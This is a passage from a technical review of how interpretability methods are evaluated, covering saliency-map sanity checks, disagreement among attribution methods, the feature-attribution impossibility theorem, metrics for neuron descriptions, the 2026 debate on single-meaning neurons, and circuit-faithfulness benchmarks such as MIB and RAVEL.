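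*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative signals on their way back through the network, failed the tests. Its maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, although it had done well on other metrics. A developer could not use the maps to find out what the network had learned, even though their sharp outlines may look convincing.

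Passing the tests is weak evidence for a method, since a map can respond to the weights and still misdescribe what they do. Failing them may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. The researchers built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, highlighting the object that determined the label. When a photograph contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

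### Testing the metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether the metrics themselves are reliable. They trained a network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and scored four methods on all 10,000 test images: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, another method that passes relevance back through the layers. They added an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a baseline.

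Their main metric was a form of deletion. If f(x₀) is the model's probability for the intact image and f(xₖ) its probability after k steps, then over L steps

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum of [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)] for k = 1 to L

averaged over the images. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, a high score was good. When they deleted the least relevant first, a low score was good, because those pixels should hardly matter. They filled the gaps either with the average colour of the dataset or with random colours. A third metric, which they call faithfulness, changed one pixel at a time and correlated the change in probability with the pixel's relevance.

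When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient times input ranked first if the deleted pixels were filled with an average colour, and SHAP ranked first if they were filled randomly. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition best, SHAP third and gradient times input last. An edge detector can rank at the top here without using any information about the network, because it gives low scores to large plain areas such as sky, and painting over these with an average colour removes little that the network needs.

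The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. For the same method, the correlation between the faithfulness metric and deletion of the most relevant pixels ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. Even versions of a metric that differed only in fill colour had correlations of just 0.57 to 0.77.

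Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, so they say their results show that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend using several metrics and running the same checks on one's own model before trusting a ranking.

### When the methods disagree

Practitioners need metrics partly because attribution methods often give different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the raw scores differed. With opposite signs, a past bankruptcy might count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

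Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement is stricter than counting the top features two methods share, because a shared feature counts only if it has the same position in both lists. One study compared six methods using these and other measures on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. For the news classifier, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

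Agreement scores need as much care as the other metrics. One of the tables describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. On the defendants' data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected if the first pair measures how steeply the output responds to a feature and the second measures how much the feature's current value contributes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference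 to use and how large a neighbourhood counts as local. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that studies should report them.

Users currently have little basis for choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. The participants picked SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it and gradient times input in 7.0%, often because of a method's reputation or because the result matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on a personal rule of thumb, 36% had no way of resolving them and 14% suggested measuring fidelity. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead describes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Users then don't have to choose between methods, though methods that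 agree can still be wrong in the same way.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) started from how people use feature attributions. In recourse, a refused loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. In spurious feature detection, a hospital wants to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. Both want to know what the model would do if a feature changed, which has a true answer that anyone with access to the model can check.

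Their theorem covers every method with two properties. An attribution method is complete if the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f(X) over the reference

A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and (under some smoothness conditions) Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to trust the methods.

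The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that some of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

Now suppose a user must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", by looking only at the attribution. Sensitivity here is another name for recall, with the second behaviour as the positive class, and has nothing to do with Yeh and colleagues' metric. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each over all the models in question and prove that

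specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule for reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

A model with income as its only feature shows why. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 and the reference income is zero. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(40,000) − f(0). Models A and B both give a 0.5 probability of approval at each of these incomes, so both attributions are zero. But around 40,000, A's output rises with income and B's falls, so a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt under B. If a user who sees a zero says "rises" with probability t, the answer is right for A with probability t and for B with probability 1 − t, which always add up to 1.

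The general proof works the same way. Whatever the model does near the applicant, one can change its behavior further away, where part of the reference lies, to give the attribution any value. The class of models is rich enough to include the changed model. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a model that adds up separate effects, the score for income depends only on the income part.

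So a positive score does not necessarily mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the feature is irrelevant. People do draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP computes) that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They found the true answers by moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, then used ROC curves to measure how well each method's scores predicted those answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both for recourse and for spurious features. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much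 better. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but the test concerned single pixels, and people usually look for larger regions in a heat map.

### What the theorem leaves open

SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the problem is what those requirements fail to guarantee. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

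The result covers only methods that are both complete and linear, and it does not apply when the model is known to be simple. For a linear model, all the methods in the study recover the behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient perfectly identifies whether the output is sensitive to that feature, which complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to do. The gradient can still fail for larger changes. Training might also produce networks regular enough to make SHAP informative, although the experiments found little sign of this. SHAP scores still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and the reference output among the features. The theorem does not establish whether seeing that division helps people, which has to be tested with user studies.

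Once the end use is fixed, a user with access to the model can often skip the attribution and query the model directly. To find out whether it uses a feature, the user sets the feature to random values within the range of interest, leaves everything else alone and watches for a change in the output. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, the range has width δ, and a change of at least ε counts as significant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n queries can give

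specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and a significant change of 1%, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. This works where SHAP has no guarantee because the queries test the model in the neighbourhood the user is asking about, while a SHAP score also depends on the model's behaviour at the reference.

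Testing takes many more queries when several features have to change together. With the same settings, a ten-pixel watermark requires roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90% sensitivity, and this number rises exponentially with the number of pixels. Some methods need fewer queries, such as searching for the smallest mask that changes the prediction, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established which end uses these methods are guaranteed to work for.

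## Describing what a neuron or feature responds to

A neuron description such as "activates on words about ships" applies to every possible input, including the great majority on which the neuron is inactive, whereas a heat map explains a single output. This makes descriptions easier to check than heat maps, because anyone with the model can run it on new texts and see whether the neuron activates where the description implies it should.

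### A description as a classifier

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give this check a general form that they call NeuronEval. It takes a set of inputs and two lists with one entry per input. The activation vector contains the neuron's activation on each input. The concept vector records whether each input fits the description, according to a labelled dataset, human raters or a language model. If researchers count only the highest activations as "active", the description becomes a classifier that predicts when the neuron is active. Write a for the activation vector and c for the concept vector, both reduced to ones and zeros. Then

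recall = (a · c) / |a|

precision = (a · c) / |c|

IoU = (a · c) / (|a| + |c| − a · c)

where |a| is the number of inputs that activate the neuron, |c| is the number that fit the description, and a · c is the number that do both. Recall is therefore the share of activating inputs that the description covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the neuron. IoU, short for "intersection over union", falls with either kind of mistake. The same formulas work for an SAE feature or a probe, since each also produces one number per input.

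Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with a neuron that activates only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three pets, but it also covers the other three pictures, which don't activate the neuron. "Dog" has perfect precision because both pictures it covers activate the neuron, although it misses the cat. Only IoU ranks the correct description above all the others.

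Some common ways of checking descriptions have the same weaknesses. Researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures recall alone. Raters who see two dogs and a cat can agree with "animal" because they aren't shown the bear, which doesn't activate the neuron. Other researchers have a generative model produce new inputs from the description and check whether the neuron activates on them. This favours overly narrow descriptions, since pictures generated from "dog" would all activate the pets neuron.

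### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics by taking correct descriptions and damaging them in two ways. In the Missing Labels test, they deleted each positive label in the concept vector with probability one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the Extra Labels test, they gave positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels had roughly doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should give the damaged version a lower score.

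A metric passed only if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. This had to hold both for real neurons from vision and language models and for idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real neurons.

| Metric | Score fell: missing labels | Score fell: extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
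| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

No other metric passed, though the results for two were inconclusive. Correlation measures how closely the activations and the concept labels rise and fall together, and cosine similarity does much the same without first subtracting the averages.

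Most of the failures happen because activations are rare, so false positives barely lower accuracy or AUC. Suppose a neuron activates on 50 of 100,000 inputs, and a description matches those 50 and 50 others. Precision and IoU fall from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only to 99.95% and AUC to about 0.9998. Among idealised neurons that activate on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels test. Many real units activate far less often, and researchers deliberately train SAE features to activate rarely.

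A real description that is too broad covers related things, so random labels may seem artificial. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the Extra Labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

Passing only means that a metric detects these two faults, so they also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew. In the final layer of an image classifier, for instance, each neuron stands for one class. They used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description, then used AUPRC to measure how well the metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, then cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC (also one of the metrics tested) at 0.84, F1 and IoU at 0.81, accuracy at 0.72, and recall at 0.67.

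Precision failed the first pair of tests but still reached 0.80, almost as high as F1. A metric may easily separate "dog" from "lorry" even if it cannot separate "dog" from "pet". Cosine similarity did well in both experiments, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, so Oikarinen and colleagues are wary of it. Neurons in the middle of a network may be messier than neurons that training assigns to a class.

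*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a description as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept. "All" and "only" can each be false, so a metric that cannot detect one of these errors is unreliable by itself, whatever the description is used for. Recall alone is therefore not enough, although a bank that mainly fears missed frauds could reasonably choose a fraud detector by it. A description's intended use still affects which error is worse. Someone who plans to switch a neuron off needs to know everything it responds to, so a description that is too narrow could do more damage than one that is too broad.

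### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Describing hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand is impractical. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) automated both the writing and the scoring of descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They collected the texts that most strongly activated each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and had GPT-4 write a short description from them. They then gave the description to a language model without access to the real activations and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

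Suppose a neuron's activations on the four words of "The old ship sank" are 0, 0, 9 and 3. The simulator, given the description "words about ships", predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, even though the simulator missed "sank". Predictions half as large would have scored the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

OpenAI's post of the same name reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even the good scores were probably too high, because Bills and colleagues took half of the scored texts from those that activated the neuron most and the other half at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs this way, with 25 of each kind, correlation no longer passed the Extra Labels test, because the score fell for only 60% of real neurons.

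For example, the overly broad description of the neuron that activates on 50 of 100,000 inputs is wrong about 50 other inputs, and 25 random inputs have only about a 1 in 80 chance of including any of them. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the inputs that activate the neuron, as recall does. Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team, had noticed that the descriptions were too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later tested the GPT-4 descriptions and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

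Two other scores, detection and fuzzing, use yes-or-no answers from the judging model. In detection, the judge reads the description and a set of passages, and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether those are the tokens the description refers to. Suppose a feature responds to the word "anchor" in texts about sailing. The description "texts about sailing" could score well on detection because it picks out the right passages, but badly on fuzzing because it does not identify the word that matters. Detection also usually compares strongly activating passages with random ones, so it is likely to be lenient towards broad descriptions for the same reason as simulation.

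### Whether the scores are repeatable

If these scores measure something about a feature, scoring it again with a different sample of text should give a similar result. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features per experiment. They scored the same features several times, changing one choice at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description, or the description's wording but not its meaning.

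They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means a feature keeps its score when the researchers change the setup. They treat values of 0.75 or higher as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell below gives Pythia first and Apertus second. Purity, the fourth score, measures how well a feature's strongest activations are confined to the concept.

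| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely changes its simulation and detection scores. But a different random draw from the same texts changes a feature's simulation score so much that the first score barely predicts the second. Fuzzing is unstable in every row, even when only the wording changes, so it seems to depend on surface wording as well as meaning.

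Averages hide most of this variation in scores. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Yet for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce, or less. The average for a whole dictionary is therefore more reliable than a selection of the ten best-described features to study or steer with. Researchers cannot find the problem by comparing the descriptions, which stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

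Some of the variation may be real, since a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, where the ten best features by simulation score still overlapped less than chance would predict. A low ICC also doesn't necessarily mean that a score is mostly noise. If all the features were equally well described, there would be no variance between them, and even a little noise would bring the ICC close to zero. A low ICC therefore shows only that the score is bad at ranking these features.

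van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they are correct.

### What a unit responds to and what it does

All the scores so far compare a description with the inputs that activate a unit, so a description can score perfectly and still leave out the unit's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description and score would be the same in either case, but switching the neuron off would have quite different effects.

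*Circuit Insights* recounts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at how a feature changes the model's logits, as well as which inputs trigger it. Logits are the scores for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. *Circuit Insights* uses a version of this method. When a feature is active, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations. Multiplying that pattern by the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into logits gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with unusually high numbers are the ones the feature promotes most directly. For the capital-letter neuron, these should mostly be capitalised words. For the sentence counter, they might show no pattern, because later layers would have to turn the count into words.

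The output side is also harder to check. *Circuit Insights* runs the model on each candidate trigger token and keeps the token only if the feature activates. It has no such test for the promoted tokens, which can be noisy, so it makes them an optional part of the description.

Intervening on the neuron is a more direct test. In its second type of test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* assumes that if a description is correct, the neuron carries the concept from the input to the model's behaviour, so changing the neuron should change what the model does with the concept. The paper found little to no causal effect of this kind for neurons with the most confident GPT-4 descriptions. A label that sounds right and predicts a neuron's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that steering with that neuron will have the intended effect.

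Oikarinen and colleagues limit their study to input-based descriptions, the most common kind. A description with a high correlation is a good account of which inputs activate a unit. To change a model's behaviour, researchers need a different metric and possibly a different description.

### How many neurons have one job?

In October 2026, researchers publicly debated how many neurons have a single meaning, and much of the disagreement was about what to count. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October. He argued that most neurons have one function that people can understand, and that he and others had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together at random.

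Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, though researchers had long cited it as a neuron with two unrelated meanings. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also activates on foxes and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

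He estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is apparently one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, counted separately. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. People soon compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that the 2023 project had interpreted.

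The 1.7% is the share of GPT-2's neurons whose descriptions had good simulation scores. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4's short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of roughly 307,000 neurons. Cammarata's re-examination of GPT-2 gives a third figure.

| | 2023 project | Re-examination | New audit |
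|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | A short description predicts over half the variance in activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first two columns concern the same network, so its neurons cannot have become cleaner between the two measurements. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% must come from better tools, a different criterion or both. Sampling error cannot explain it, since the margin of error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points. A difference between the two models explains at most the remaining 20 points, and the switch from neurons to poles may account for part of that.

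A neuron can easily satisfy the new criterion and fail the old one. In one language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. He counts this as one concept, which seems reasonable. But GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have described the neuron as responding to "pr", and a simulator given that description would have predicted no activation on the web addresses.

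A simulation score can be low because the neuron has several meanings, because the description is poor, or because the simulator is poor. The old figure therefore did not estimate how many neurons have one meaning. OpenAI said in 2023 that some neurons might represent single concepts that people have no words for. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a researcher who knows no thermodynamics looking at a unit that tracks entropy. The unit responds both to heat and to two gases mixing, so the researcher concludes that it has two meanings. Cammarata makes a similar point when he calls polysemanticity, the property of having several meanings, "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

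The new criterion has the opposite problem, because an imaginative person, or a language model, could find some common thread in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy manufactures or grows. "Made in Italy" is a credible description only if the neuron also responds to Italian typewriters and ignores Japanese sports cars. Checking this tests the description's recall and precision on new inputs. Cammarata's snail and dobermann are evidence of this sort for the V-shape neuron, but the "has one main job" criterion does not itself require such evidence.

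Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises a similar objection. He finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of the examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The newsletter thezvi considers the work important but says the jump in interpretability from 1.7% to 90% is not based on a like-for-like comparison.

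Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a companion paper with more detail. A fair comparison would give the new descriptions to a simulator and measure the correlation on random texts from both models, or report F1. Until someone does that, the 90% is an expert's estimate of how many neurons make sense on inspection. The estimate may well be right, but it does not measure how accurately the descriptions predict activations.

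Cammarata has since moved away from describing neurons by their inputs. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as writing that a neuron's effect on the information passing through it matters more than what it detects, and that it often acts as a gate for part of the network. If so, descriptions could score well on every input-based metric and still miss much of what neurons do. Nanda's other objection would apply even if a neuron's inputs and its effects were both described accurately. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would show this.

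## Locating the components that compute a behaviour

A circuit is a set of components proposed to work together to produce a behaviour, such as GPT-2 completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A description of one neuron doesn't identify such a set. To test a circuit, researchers remove the information about the sentence carried by the rest of the network and check whether the model still predicts "Mary".

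### Running the circuit alone

Researchers patch all the activations outside the circuit at once, using the method from the France-and-Italy example. The replacements come from a counterfactual input, which is a second sentence with a different answer. Here it could be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, which makes the answer "John". Only the circuit now carries information about who gave the apple in the original sentence, so if the model still ranks "Mary" above "John", that ranking comes from the circuit.

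Researchers usually measure the preference as m, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Mueller and colleagues put it on a scale where 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the intact model:

faithfulness f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The empty circuit is the model with every component set to its counterfactual value. Suppose m is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and that it is 4 for the intact model and −2 for the empty circuit. A circuit with an m of 2.5 then has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75, and one with an m of 5.5 has a faithfulness of 7.5/6, or 1.25.

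A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that push the model towards the wrong answer, because it then favours "Mary" more strongly than the model does. The circuit at 1.25 therefore matches the model no better than the one at 0.75. Published circuits can be much further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and 0.07 for another in the larger Gemma. The Gemma score rose slowly towards 1, with some reversals, as the researchers added more features to the circuit.

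### Completeness and minimality

The whole network always has a faithfulness of 1, so faithfulness alone can't tell a good circuit from an enormous one. Researchers also want a circuit to be complete, meaning that it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal, meaning that it includes nothing superfluous. In terms of m, the usual definitions are:

complete: for every set K of components in the circuit, m(circuit without K) ≈ m(model without K)

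minimal: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of the others for which m(circuit without K) and m(circuit without K and v) clearly differ

Backup components show why the definitions need the set K. Suppose attention head A (a component that moves information between tokens) normally supplies the name, and head B does so only when A fails. A circuit with A but not B can be perfectly faithful. However, if researchers knock out A, the circuit fails while the full model still supplies the name, so the circuit is incomplete. Disabling A would therefore not remove the behaviour from the model, though even a complete circuit may not be a good guide to editing. Adding B makes the circuit complete. Removing B alone then changes nothing, but removing it when A is in K does, so the circuit is still minimal.

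A circuit of 30 components has over a billion subsets, so researchers do not check them all. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has no separate completeness score and measures minimality by circuit size. It gives higher scores to methods whose circuits are faithful while using few of the model's connections.

### Helping performance or copying the model

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted every component with a strong effect, including those that make it worse. A component that pushes towards "John" is clutter for the first group and part of the explanation for the second. MIB therefore has two metrics, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

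CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Cₖ is the circuit that a method finds when limited to a share k of the model's connections. The researchers measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. If one method's circuits score about 0.9 at nearly every size and another's score about 1.6, the second has the better CPR (1.6 against 0.9) and the first has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.6). CPR is more useful for finding what makes a model good at arithmetic, and CMD for finding why it makes mistakes.

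Besides the model with the planted circuit, the benchmark uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small by current standards. One of the two sets of multiple-choice questions asks about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and the other asks about school science. Not every model is tested on every task. For example, GPT-2 gets 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences right but only 6% of the colour questions, so it has no mechanism worth looking for on the colour task.

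Exact patching, the most direct search method, replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by a gradient. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several steps between the two inputs, much as Integrated Gradients does. NAP-IG scores neurons instead of connections, UGS trains a mask that switches connections off, and information flow routes (IFR) compares activations without intervening.

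| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2: CMD | CPR | Colour questions, Llama-3.1: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG (inputs version) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.97 | not run | not run |
| NAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.87 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

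Averaged over all tasks and models, the inputs version of EAP-IG did best on both metrics, though the best method on average can still do badly in a particular case. On the colour questions with Llama-3.1, NAP-IG had the best CPR but a poor CMD, more than three times that of EAP. With Gemma-2, it again had the best CPR and a poor CMD on these questions. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers built the circuits. For CPR they picked the components with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores.

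Exact patching does not reliably give the best results either. On the Mary-and-John sentences in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.49, worse than the 0.01 for a version of EAP-IG. This may be partly because the researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples, as it is slow, but they also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

Both metrics weight large circuits heavily. Half of the area lies between circuits with 50% of the connections and the full network, which is why even random circuits have a CPR of about 0.25. Circuits with less than 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the range. For finding a circuit small enough to study by hand, f at that size is more useful.

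### Where a variable is stored

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but not what they represent. MIB's second track tests claims such as "these directions in layer 12 store whether to carry the one". Researchers write down a simple algorithm for the task and match one of its variables to features of the network. They then perform an interchange intervention, which sets those features to the values they have on a different input. They make the same swap in the algorithm.

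Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the algorithm computes 17 + 25 with the carry taken from 30 + 47, it answers 32 instead of 42. If the features store the carry, the same swap should make the network answer 32 too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

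For the carry, the best method on Llama-3.1 agreed with the algorithm 54% of the time on average and 65% in its best layer. On Gemma-2, the results were at chance. The score doesn't show whether these models have no carry variable or store it in a form that the methods can't find.

High scores can also be ambiguous. On the easier science questions, replacing an entire activation vector in Gemma-2 transferred the answer letter in 100% of swaps at the best layer. This reveals little, because replacing everything at the right point near the output naturally carries over the other input's answer. The benchmark therefore also tests a second variable, the position of the correct option in the list. On this variable, whole-vector replacement reached 74% at its best layer, compared with 88% for distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions to pass interchange tests. DAS had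 the best results overall, while SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, make isolation an explicit demand. Take the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", and suppose researchers set a supposed continent feature to its value for Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". But when they make the same change on the prompt "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French". The two demands give two scores, which the benchmark averages:

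Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the new entity's value

Iso = share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

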